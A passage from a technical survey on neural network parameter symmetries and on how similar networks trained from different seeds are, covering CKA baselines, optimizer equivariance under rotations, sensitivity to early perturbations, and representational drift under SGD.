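are identical, although the first network meets the lemma's conditions. The tent network raises a similar problem for the survey by Zhao and colleagues. They summarize a 2020 result as ruling out extra symmetries in such networks unless two units switch on and off at the same boundary. The tent's three units switch at three different points, so the statement needs further conditions.

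Deng and colleagues study rules that map every weight setting of a deep ReLU network to one with the same function. They prove that if such a rule is smooth enough for its behavior near one point to determine it everywhere, it can only reorder and scale the units. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two units or channels in every hidden layer. It does not rule out extra equivalences at particular weight settings, such as those with inactive units.

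In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show that a deep ReLU network's function determines its weights, up to reordering and scaling, in an open region of weight space. Such a region can be small, and Deng and colleagues leave open for which deep architectures the same holds for almost all weights. In experiments described in the survey, Grigsby and colleagues (2023) found that wider networks were more likely to have no hidden symmetry, and deeper networks less likely.

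Tran and colleagues restate a 2025 theorem about a single attention layer. Suppose every head's four matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product, which is true of almost all weights. Then two layers with the same function have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in the matrices $U$ and $V$. Tran and colleagues extend this result to rotary encodings, where $U$ is restricted to the smaller set of matrices.

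A full transformer stacks many such layers, and the theorem does not automatically extend to the whole stack. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) still described the question of which weight changes preserve the function as open for deep networks with softmax attention. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (October 2026) studies deep attention with normalization.

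## How similar are networks trained from different seeds?

Parameter symmetries allow two networks with distant weights to compute exactly the same function. Networks trained from different seeds rarely compute the same function, so their similarity has to be measured. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan compared the weights and predictions of image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019). Checkpoints from one run had similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, but runs from different random starts differed in both. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak connected the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer. They could join good networks with the same architecture this way with little or no loss of accuracy. So two networks can make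 different predictions and still have hidden layers that are nearly interchangeable when a simple trained layer connects them.

### Thirty-two GPT-2 models

Speck and Shepard measured how one training example affects a finished GPT-2 model, and compared that effect with the differences between seeds. They trained 32 models on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with eight seeds under each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one row of one batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was either the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for the Beatles' drummer, a similar story about an invented pianist, or random keyboard characters. The fourth condition left the batch unchanged. This gives 28 pairs of unmodified models with different seeds, and 24 pairs that share a seed and differ in one row.

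The 28 pairs come from only eight models, so they are not independent. Even so, the loss barriers fall into two clearly separate groups, ranging from 4.66 to 6.05 between seeds and from 0.115 to 0.189 between copies. Speck and Shepard recomputed eight of these barriers on four times as much text, and none changed by more than 1.3%.

The content of the passage made no detectable difference to the weights or the barrier. The average distance from the unmodified copy was between 233 and 237 for all three passages. The average barriers for the true and invented stories differed by 0.007, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.032 or more.

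The models learned the passages at first. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that had seen one of the two stories had about 0.04 lower loss on it than models that had seen the other. This held for all eight seeds, but by the end of training the difference was no longer detectable. The gap between the copies' losses on the same training batch also shrank, from 0.010–0.014 around step 300 to about 0.0015 at the last step. Over the same period, their weights moved much farther apart.

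### Two ratios

At the end of training, the copies were 44.1% as far apart as models with different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. Speck and Shepard urge caution about both ratios.

The distance between seeds, 532.9, includes differences in how the models number their units. Matching the units first would reduce that distance and raise the ratio, so Speck and Shepard call 44.1% a lower bound. They argue that the distance between copies, 235.0, needs no such correction because copies inherit the same numbering. This argument is convincing for reordering, but attention heads also have continuous symmetries, and two copies could drift apart along those without any change in function. Finding the corrected ratio would require matching the weights in both kinds of pair.

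Unlike distance, the barrier has limited room to increase. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$. The worst blend of two seeds has a loss of about 8.1, almost two thirds of the way from a trained model's loss to that of uniform guessing. If this limit holds down the barrier between seeds, then 3.0% is too high.

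The factor of 15 is probably an underestimate, because correcting for unit numbering between seeds and for the limit on the barrier would each widen the gap between the two ratios. However, it comes from only one model size, one corpus and one injection step.

### What a high CKA is worth

The CKA of 0.88 to 0.99 between Speck and Shepard's seeds is high, but unrelated networks can also score well above 0. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports a mean CKA of 0.674 over blocks 4 to 11 for two language models with random, untrained weights. This result comes from a single pair of models and a different set of sentences, so it is only a rough baseline for the GPT-2 figures.

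Random networks can have similar representations because they receive the same inputs. Suppose the rows of $Z$ are the centered inputs, and each network multiplies them by its own random matrix $W$ with $D$ columns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/D$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ZWW^{\top}Z^{\top}\right]=ZZ^{\top}.$$

Each network's representational similarity matrix (RSM) is therefore a noisy copy of the RSM of the inputs. If the inputs vary equally along $m$ directions, the CKA between the two random layers is about

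$$\frac{D}{D+m+1}.$$

Two untrained linear networks with random weights and 1,000 units each have a CKA of 0.91 if their shared inputs vary equally in 100 directions. With 1,000 directions, the CKA is 0.50. Nonlinear functions and multiple layers weaken this effect in real networks, but part of any high CKA can still come from the shared inputs.

CKA also does not identify which features two networks share. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives this warning when it uses CKA to compare all 435 pairs among 30 seeds of a small language model.

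### Predictions can diverge while the loss falls

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the outputs of models from PolyPythia, a collection of language models trained repeatedly with different seeds. They took five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At checkpoints throughout training, they computed the KL divergence between the seeds' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of text. The similarity between seeds went through four phases:

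| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly the same probability for every token | Almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | Tokens by overall frequency, mostly ignoring context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens based increasingly on context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Tokens based on more distant context too | Rises slowly in larger models |

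The models' loss fell throughout, including in the third phase. Two models can both improve while their predictions become less alike. Suppose there are three possible next tokens and the first is correct. Early on, both models give the probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so their KL divergence is 0. Later, one gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Each model's loss has fallen from 1.61 to 0.51, but the KL divergence between them has risen to 0.22.

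The fourth phase begins around when the models form induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the heads form at about the time the phase begins. Larger models become similar again faster. The smallest never do, and their predictions end up about as far apart as they were at the start.

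The average also hides large differences between tokens. Seeds agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens end up less similar than they were before training. Untrained models agree only because they all give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so two trained models can disagree about a rare name and still both predict it better than they did at the start.

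CKA could easily miss such disagreements. In ordinary text, frequent tokens make up most of the probe inputs, so rare tokens have little influence on the score. The GPT-2 models are within PolyPythia's range of sizes, so they could differ substantially on rare words despite their high CKA.

The divergence and slow reconvergence also appeared in MultiBERT, a collection of models that fill in missing words, although it has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the PolyPythia models broadly followed all four phases. The exact step ranges may be less general, because the early phases overlap with the period when PolyPythia's learning rate was still rising.

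### Which layers become similar, and when

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared image classifiers trained from different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Instead of using CKA, they found the best map from one network's activations to the other's and then measured the correlation. They did this for three kinds of map, allowing any linear map, only rotations and reflections, or only reorderings of the units.

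In four convolutional architectures, similarity was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Training increased similarity most in the deeper layers. Compared with untrained networks, the average score under rotation was 145% higher in the first half of the network and 494% higher in the second half. Similarity in the first few layers changed little, and in some cases fell slightly. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers are almost linear functions of the image even before training, so they are easy to map onto each other.

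*TextTeacher* (2026) reports the same decline in similarity with depth, measured by CKA, across three seeds of a small vision transformer. Adding a language-based training objective made the later layers more similar, so similarity between seeds depends partly on how the networks are trained.

Rotations worked almost as well as arbitrary linear maps. Reordering the units gave lower scores, though still well above chance, which suggests that some individual units have counterparts in the other network. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network's activations before looking for the best reordering. If the match did not depend on individual units, the rotation would not change the scores. In ResNet-18, scores across layers fell from 0.20–0.72 to 0.15–0.58, and in VGG-19 from 0.29–0.80 to 0.17–0.56. Convolutional networks therefore share some individual units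 as well as their overall geometry.

In vision transformers, the random rotation made no detectable difference. The near-zero cosine between the raw activations of GPT-2 seeds is, by itself, consistent with either a reordering or a more general rotation, but the vision transformer result suggests a general rotation. The residual stream's rotation symmetry may explain this, because it lets a transformer store a feature along almost any direction. The evidence is indirect, however, because Kapoor and colleagues ran this test on image models and used only one token per image.

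Most of the final similarity appeared in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked, and this was also true of networks trained without labels. In language models with 160 million weights, similarity peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then stayed level or declined slightly, although prediction kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architecture contribute more to similarity than the final solution to the task does.

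The results for networks trained without labels support this conclusion, but the fact that the similarity arose within one epoch is weaker evidence. One epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million images, enough for a network to learn a lot about the task. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when in that epoch the similarity arose, and they note that their scores could miss subtle changes later in training.

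Measured similarity also depends on the probe images. On 17 sets of altered or unusual images, the networks' early layers were about as similar as on ordinary photographs, but their later layers were less similar. The later layers were least similar on the image sets where the networks were least accurate.

### Noise and the amount of data

Networks can also learn different representations because the training data do not determine a single answer. Umar and Laio (2026) studied this in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* by giving each network its own sample of noisy data. Their score measures how well an input's nearest neighbors in one representation predict its neighbors in the other. It is 0 for unrelated representations and has no upper limit.

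For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derive the similarity exactly. The inputs have $d$ dimensions and there are $n$ training examples, so $\alpha=n/d$ is the number of examples per dimension. The targets come from a fixed linear rule plus random noise, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. For $\alpha>1$, the correlation between the directions that two networks learn is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\dfrac{1}{\alpha-1}},$$

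and their similarity score increases with $\rho$. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.98 at ten examples per dimension, 0.83 at two and 0.33 at 1.1. It falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

At $\alpha=1$, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training target exactly, including the noise. The data barely vary along some input directions, so even a little noise greatly changes the weights for those directions. The noise differs between networks, so the directions they learn become unrelated. With fewer examples than dimensions, the similarity partly recovers, and the correlation is 0.36 at $\alpha=0.5$. The derivation assumes that both data sets vary along the same principal directions and that training starts from small weights, but simulations agree with it.

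Umar and Laio found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images. Replacing some labels with random ones made the representations less similar, and similarity was lowest near the point where the network could only just fit all its training data. The networks in each pair started with the same weights but trained on separate sets of images, so the differences came from the data, not the seed. Networks that performed better on new data did not always have more similar representations.

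### Seeds that choose different codes

Changing the seed can change the geometry of a network's representations even when the training data are identical. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained a small network with ten seeds on addition and another ten on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They started from unusually small weights, which tend to produce orderly embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers inside the network. The embeddings looked different from seed to seed, but each matched a particular Fourier frequency in the statistics of the training data.

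Modular addition shows why different frequencies can all work. With $p$ numbers, a network can place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. For any $k$, adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. But $k$ determines which numbers are neighbors on the circle. When $p=7$, the neighbors of 0 are 1 and 6 if $k=1$, but 2 and 5 if $k=3$.

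For two such circles, CKA can be exactly 0. The inner product of the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ is $\cos(2\pi k(a-b)/p)$. If the second network uses a frequency $k'$, the numerator of CKA is the sum over all pairs

$$\sum_{a,b}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{p}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k'(a-b)}{p},$$

which is zero unless $k'$ equals $k$ or $p-k$. Both embeddings are equally suitable for addition, but CKA gives them the lowest possible score. Real embeddings can mix several frequencies, which would raise the score. Modular addition is also an extreme case, because it has an unusually large number of equally good codes.

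### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself:

$$h_t=\tanh(W_hh_{t-1}+W_xx_t+b).$$

Two recurrent networks trained from different seeds can have similar activations but differ in how those activations change over time. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reduced each network's dynamics to a graph and found that, for several tasks, training led to a few qualitatively different solutions.

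Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined what influences this variety. They trained 3,400 networks, usually 50 seeds for each setting, on four tasks from neuroscience: storing bits, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing sine waves and keeping track of a moving position. They stopped training at a fixed loss for each task, so networks on the same task performed about equally well. They then compared them in three ways:

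- **Behavior.** They doubled the length of the trial or of the delay and measured how much the loss varied between seeds.
- **Dynamics.** They fitted a linear rule to the way each network's activity moves from one step to the next, and compared these rules after the best rotation or reflection.
- **Weights.** They measured the distance between the recurrent matrices $W_h$ after the best reordering of the units.

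The table shows how each change affected the similarity between seeds.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More similar | Farther apart | More similar |
| Stronger feature learning | More similar | Farther apart | Less similar |
| Larger network | More similar | Closer | More similar |
| Penalty for complex or dense weights | More similar | Closer | More similar |

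Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding input and output channels. For the task of comparing pulses, they also lengthened the delay or required an additional output. Each change made the dynamics more similar and the weights more distant. The researchers attribute this to feature learning, in which a network develops new internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. They argue that harder tasks require more feature learning, which moves the weights farther from their starting values. When they increased feature learning directly, the dynamics again became more similar and the weights more distant, but behavior became more varied, perhaps because the networks overfitted to trials of the original length.

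The results for weights are harder to interpret than those for dynamics. The distance between networks' weights grows if training makes the weights larger, even if the solutions are no more varied. The distance also corrects only for the order of the units, so part of it could come from sign flips of tanh units.

Distances are also hard to compare across network sizes because Huang and colleagues divide them by the number of weights, which is $n^2$ for a network with $n$ units. The distance between independent random matrices grows only in proportion to $n$ if their entries have a fixed typical size. In Huang and colleagues' setup, the typical entry grows with $\sqrt n$, so the distance grows as $n^{1.5}$, which is still slower than $n^2$. The normalized distance would therefore fall as networks grow, even if their weights were unrelated.

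Huang and colleagues' results support the idea that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions, at least when solutions are compared by their dynamics. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this explains why representations are similar, because the similarity appears so early in training. The two findings are compatible, since Huang and colleagues compared finished networks across tasks of different difficulty, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly followed networks through training on one task. When Huang and colleagues compared the geometry of the activations instead of their dynamics, task difficulty and the other three factors did not have the same effects.

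## When do the weights separate, and do they ever stop moving?

Early in training, networks with different seeds develop similar representations, but their weights remain far apart. This is partly because gradient descent doesn't favor any one of a network's symmetric copies over the others.

### Starting from a symmetric copy

Let $Q$ be a parameter symmetry that preserves Euclidean length, such as a reordering of hidden units. In weight space, $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, so $QQ^{\top}=I$, and the loss satisfies $L(Q\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $Q^{\top}\nabla L(Q\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$, and multiplying by $Q$ gives

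$$\nabla L(Q\theta)=Q\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

If the original network starts at $\theta_0$ and its copy at $Q\theta_0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ takes the copy to

$$Q\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla L(Q\theta_0)=Q\big(\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_0)\big)=Q\theta_1.$$

The same argument applies to every later step, so when the original network reaches $\theta_t$, the copy reaches $Q\theta_t$. An optimizer with this property is equivariant under $Q$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, is also equivariant if both runs use the same batches, because $Q$ preserves the loss on every batch. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves equivariance for reordered units and notes that the proof extends to SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients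 to each step.

The proof fails for symmetries that change lengths. One example is the network $f(x)=abx$ with the loss $(1-ab)^2$. Starting from $(a,b)=(0.5,\,0.5)$, gradient descent in very small steps ends at $(1,1)$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ gives the start $(1,\,0.25)$, which computes the same function. Training from there ends near $(1.25,\,0.80)$, whereas applying the same rescaling to the original endpoint would give $(2,\,0.5)$.

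Training usually starts from independent random weights, drawn from the same distribution for every unit in a layer. A starting network and a copy with its hidden units reordered are therefore equally likely, and so are the trained networks they lead to. Even if every run learned the same function with the same ten distinct hidden units, the chance that two runs put those units in the same order would be 1 in 3,628,800.

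In a tanh network, flipping the signs of all of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If the starting distribution is symmetric about zero, each unit's weights are therefore as likely to end at any given values as at their negatives, so they average zero over seeds. For two independent runs, the average inner product of a unit's two weight vectors is then zero, and their average squared distance is the sum of their average squared lengths. Training can change these lengths, but the average inner product stays zero.

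This argument applies to a run and its own symmetric copy. In practice, two runs with different seeds start from weights that no symmetry connects, and they can learn different functions, as the PolyPythia models did. Arbitrary numbering therefore accounts for only part of the distance between their weights.

The correspondence between two runs' units also seems to last through training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) trained pairs of networks independently and found the reordering that best matched their units at the end. Applying the same reordering to earlier checkpoints greatly lowered the barrier between the two runs at every stage.

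### Which optimizers respect rotations?

SGD is equivariant under every rotation that preserves the loss, and *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives a short proof for a fixed sequence of batches. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, lacks this property because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient.

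Reordering the weights reorders these averages too, and squaring removes the signs, so Adam is equivariant under reorderings and sign flips. It is not equivariant under rotations in general, because a rotation mixes the coordinates before Adam squares them. On its first step, Adam uses little more than the sign of each gradient coordinate. If the gradient is $(3,1)$, Adam steps along $(1,1)$, which is 27 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes $(\sqrt{10},0)$, Adam steps exactly along it.

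*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips are the only rotations or reflections under which Adam is equivariant for all gradients. In *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) found that Adam trained GPT-2 much more slowly after they rotated the coordinates of the loss. Adam in the rotated coordinates was even slower than a variant of Adam that uses one shared average for all weights.

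*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) considers models whose output depends on two matrices only through their product, as attention scores do. Rotating both matrices together leaves the output unchanged. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, is equivariant under these rotations, as are Muon and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole. RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor rescale or transform individual coordinates and, like Adam, are not equivariant.

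For rules that use only the current gradient, Singh adapts a 2021 theorem to describe every equivariant one. If $G$ is the gradient matrix and the rotation acts on its columns, the update must have the form

$$H(GG^{\top})\,G,$$

where $H$ is some matrix that depends only on $GG^{\top}$. The entries of $GG^{\top}$ are inner products between rows of the gradient, which a rotation preserves.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) shows that SGD remains equivariant with weight decay and with a cap on the gradient's length. It also describes an exception for Adam, whose steps barely depend on the axes when the gradients are far smaller than the constant in its denominator that prevents division by zero.

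Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two networks stayed together apart from rounding error, but Adam separated them at the first step. The gap was about ten thousand times the gap between two networks that started with a random difference of $10^{-7}$. By the end of training, the query-key products of the rotated pair differed by 56%. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) makes the same point about rotations of the residual stream, which SGD preserves and Adam does not.

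When Adam trains a transformer, all reordered copies of the final network are equally likely, but rotated copies may not be. Two initial networks that differ only by a rotation compute the same function, yet after training with Adam they can compute different functions.

### Copies that start together

Copies of one network start with identical weights, so differences in the order of their units cannot explain why they separate. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, duplicated it, and then trained the two copies with different data orders. According to Kwok and colleagues' summary, copies made very early ended up with a barrier between them, but copies made after the first few epochs did not.

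In that experiment, the copies received different batches at every later step, so it could not show how small a disturbance is enough to separate them. Kwok and colleagues therefore made a single change and kept everything else the same:

1. Train ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with SGD up to a chosen step.
2. Copy the network and slightly change the weights of one copy. The change is either the gradient of one extra batch or random noise, scaled to a chosen size.
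3. Train both copies on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images and with computations that give identical results each time. Without the change in step 2, the copies stay exactly equal.
4. At the end, measure the distance between the weights, the barrier, the barrier after reordering units, and an angle based on CKA.

Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, where the order of additions can vary between runs, so two runs with the same seed could end up with a barrier between them.

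This sensitivity falls quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them about 125 steps into a run of 25,000 (0.5% of training). The learning rate was still rising at that point, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the added stability. Halfway through training, changes had to be about 10% as large as the starting weights to produce any barrier. The GPT-2 copies that differed in one row of data fit this pattern, since they separated about 2% of the way through training and had a low barrier.

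The direction of the change mattered less at the start than later. Random noise disturbed the networks less than the gradient of an extra batch did, but both produced high barriers at step 0. Kwok and colleagues conclude that early instability comes mainly from the state of the network.

Raising the learning rate more gradually made training more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Even together, the two did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start. Adam made training less stable. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite conclusions about both.

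### Distance and barrier between the copies

Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity the butterfly effect, after the idea from chaos theory that tiny differences can grow exponentially. For gradient descent, a small difference $\delta_t$ between two copies changes at each step by approximately

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If $I-\eta H_t$ kept stretching the difference by the same factor, the difference would grow exponentially. This happens along directions in which the loss curves downward, or curves upward so sharply that each step overshoots.

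Neither the measured distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. However, the curves were almost the same for initial changes of very different sizes, so the smallest differences must have grown much faster than the largest at first. A short exponential phase near the beginning is therefore still possible.

In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the final distance and the barrier had a strong log-linear relationship. In fine-tuned language models, which start from a trained network, the relationship was weak or absent. Even in image models, a large distance does not always mean a barrier. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, then fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10. The copies ended about 40 apart, with a barrier of 0.00. Making the initial change 1,000 times larger increased the distance only from 39.4 to 40.4.

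Kwok and colleagues also tried to remove the barriers with weight matching, which reorders one network's units to bring its weights closer to the other's. In ResNet-20, this did not lower the barriers at all. They say the copies may have learned different functions, or the algorithm may have missed a reordering that would have worked. They consider the second explanation unlikely, because weight matching does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different starts.

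We would expect this because the copies share the same numbering of units, and in the fine-tuned vision transformers and BERT language models, the algorithm left every unit in its original place. But a barrier does not prove that the functions differ, and other symmetries could also separate the copies. Kwok and colleagues also found that copies with higher barriers had less similar representations in the last block before the output. This is more direct evidence that the networks differ internally, though representations can differ even when the functions are the same.

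### How long do networks remember the start?

A network could also keep some trace of its starting weights no matter how long it trains. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this by multiplying the random starting weights of a nine-layer ResNet by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds for each setting and measured how much the average test accuracy varied with the starting scale.

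| Training method (batch size 128) | Spread in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| SGD, standard settings | 0.0 |

With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this gap. The standard settings, which included a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, eliminated the drop in accuracy.

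Das and colleagues explain these differences with the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, a gradient step replaces $a$ with $a-\eta gb$ and $b$ with $b-\eta ga$. Expanding the squares gives

$$a_{t+1}^2-b_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2g_t^2)\,(a_t^2-b_t^2).$$

With infinitely small steps, $a^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value forever. With small finite steps, it shrinks, but only in proportion to $\eta^2$. Near the end of training, $g$ mostly reflects the noise from using small batches, and the variance of that noise is inversely proportional to the batch size $B$. Over $K$ steps at a constant learning rate, the total amount of forgetting is therefore governed by

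$$\frac{K\eta^2}{B}\ \text{for SGD},\qquad K\eta\lambda\ \text{for weight decay of strength }\lambda,\qquad K\eta\ \text{for Adam}.$$

For the SGD runs with a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, the first quantity is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, so both runs are far too short to remove the effect of the starting scale. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reaches 4.7, and the spread falls from 22.8 points to 9.7. Das and colleagues derived the formulas for simpler networks, so they treat them as only a guide for real ones.

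Large starting weights may also have hurt accuracy partly by slowing training down. These networks use batch normalization, so multiplying the weights of a layer it follows by 25 does not change the function but makes the gradient for those weights 25 times smaller. An SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Consistent with this, low-rate SGD took much longer to fit the training images when the starting weights were larger, while the time Adam took hardly changed.

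The experiment also varied only the overall scale of the initial weights. A network's final weights can be independent of that scale and still retain the unit order and many other details of the initialization. So Adam's low spread does not mean that different seeds reach the same point.

### Movement after the loss has settled

At a minimum of the average loss, the full gradient is zero and ordinary gradient descent stops. SGD computes each step from only a few examples, whose gradient may not be zero. If many weight settings have the same minimum loss, the resulting noise can move the network from one to another. Neuroscientists have observed a similar effect in the brain, called representational drift, where neurons' responses change while performance remains stable.

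Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out the effect exactly for a small linear model. The network receives an input $x$ with $n$ coordinates, computes the hidden activations $h=Ux$ and tries to reproduce the input as $Wh$. It has at least as many hidden units as inputs and trains on one example at a time, with weight decay of strength $\gamma$:

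$$\ell=\tfrac12\lVert x-WUx\rVert^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\lVert U\rVert_F^2\right).$$

Replacing $U$ with $QU$ and $W$ with $WQ^{\top}$ leaves this loss unchanged for any rotation $Q$, so the best solutions form a continuous surface. For example, with two independent inputs of variance 1 and two hidden units, the loss is lowest when $W$ is $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ times any rotation or reflection matrix and $U=W^{\top}$.

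Noise moves the weights both off this surface and along it. When they leave the surface, the loss rises and the gradient pushes them back, so these movements stay small and average out. Nothing pushes back against movement along the surface, so it accumulates as a random walk.

The drift is slow because it happens in two stages. On the surface itself, the gradient of a single example points only away from the surface. Once the weights have moved slightly off it, later gradients also have a small component along it. The variance of the distance from the surface is proportional to $\eta$, and the squared length of a step adds a factor of $\eta^2$, so the drift rate is proportional to $\eta^3$. For independent inputs with a standard normal distribution, the rate at which a hidden vector changes direction is

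$$D=\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2).$$

The average cosine between a hidden vector and its value $t$ steps later is about $e^{-Dt}$, where $D$ is the drift rate. Halving the learning rate makes the drift eight times slower. With ten inputs, $\gamma=0.04$ and $\eta=0.005$, $D$ is about $2.2\times10^{-12}$ per step, so the cosine would take roughly 440 billion steps to fall to 0.37. Simulations agreed with the theory, and representations of more frequent inputs drifted more slowly.

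In this model, the weights can stop moving in two ways. Without weight decay, the network can reproduce every input exactly, which makes every example's gradient zero. The weights also stop if the learning rate falls to zero, as it does at the end of many training schedules. The final point on the surface then depends on when the steps became too small to move the weights noticeably, and its loss is no lower than that of neighboring points on the surface.

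### Inputs the network has learned to ignore

A network that cannot fit every example exactly can drift even without weight decay. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that parts of the input a network has learned to ignore can cause drift.

The simplest example is a one-layer network $y=Wx$ that learns to output the $m$ directions in which its $n$-dimensional inputs vary most. It uses Oja's rule, which changes the weights by

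$$\Delta W=\eta\,y\,(x-W^{\top}y)^{\top}.$$

Split an input into the part the network represents, $x_{\parallel}$, and the part it ignores, $x_{\perp}$. After training, $y=Wx_{\parallel}$ and $x-W^{\top}y=x_{\perp}$, so the update is

$$\Delta W=\eta\,Wx_{\parallel}x_{\perp}^{\top}.$$

An input with only one of the two parts leaves the weights unchanged. If an input contains both, the update moves the weights slightly off the surface of solutions, and these deviations again lead to a random walk along it. If the represented directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones a small variance $v$, the drift rate is about

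$$\frac{\eta^3v^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m).$$

Drift therefore increases with both the variance and the number of ignored directions. A linear autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer, follows the same formula when trained with SGD, but with 32 in place of 8. In tests on images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions, drift was highest when the networks kept an intermediate number of dimensions and fell to zero when they kept all 20.

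Random noise added directly to the weights moves them along the surface immediately, without first pushing them off it. When this noise dominates, networks that keep more dimensions drift faster, and those that keep all of them still drift. Pashakhanloo suggests that experiments could use the difference in drift patterns to find out which kind of noise causes drift in the brain.

### When the geometry drifts too

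In both of these linear models, drift along the surface rotates all the hidden vectors together, so the representational similarity matrix (RSM) stays the same. Small movements off the surface change lengths and angles, but these changes average out. Comparing checkpoints with CKA would therefore show almost no drift, while the cosine similarity between their raw activations would fall.

Pashakhanloo found similar behavior in a nonlinear network trained to output a position on a ring. Each of its ten hidden units responded to part of the ring. With further training, the part each unit responded to moved, but the RSM stayed stable.

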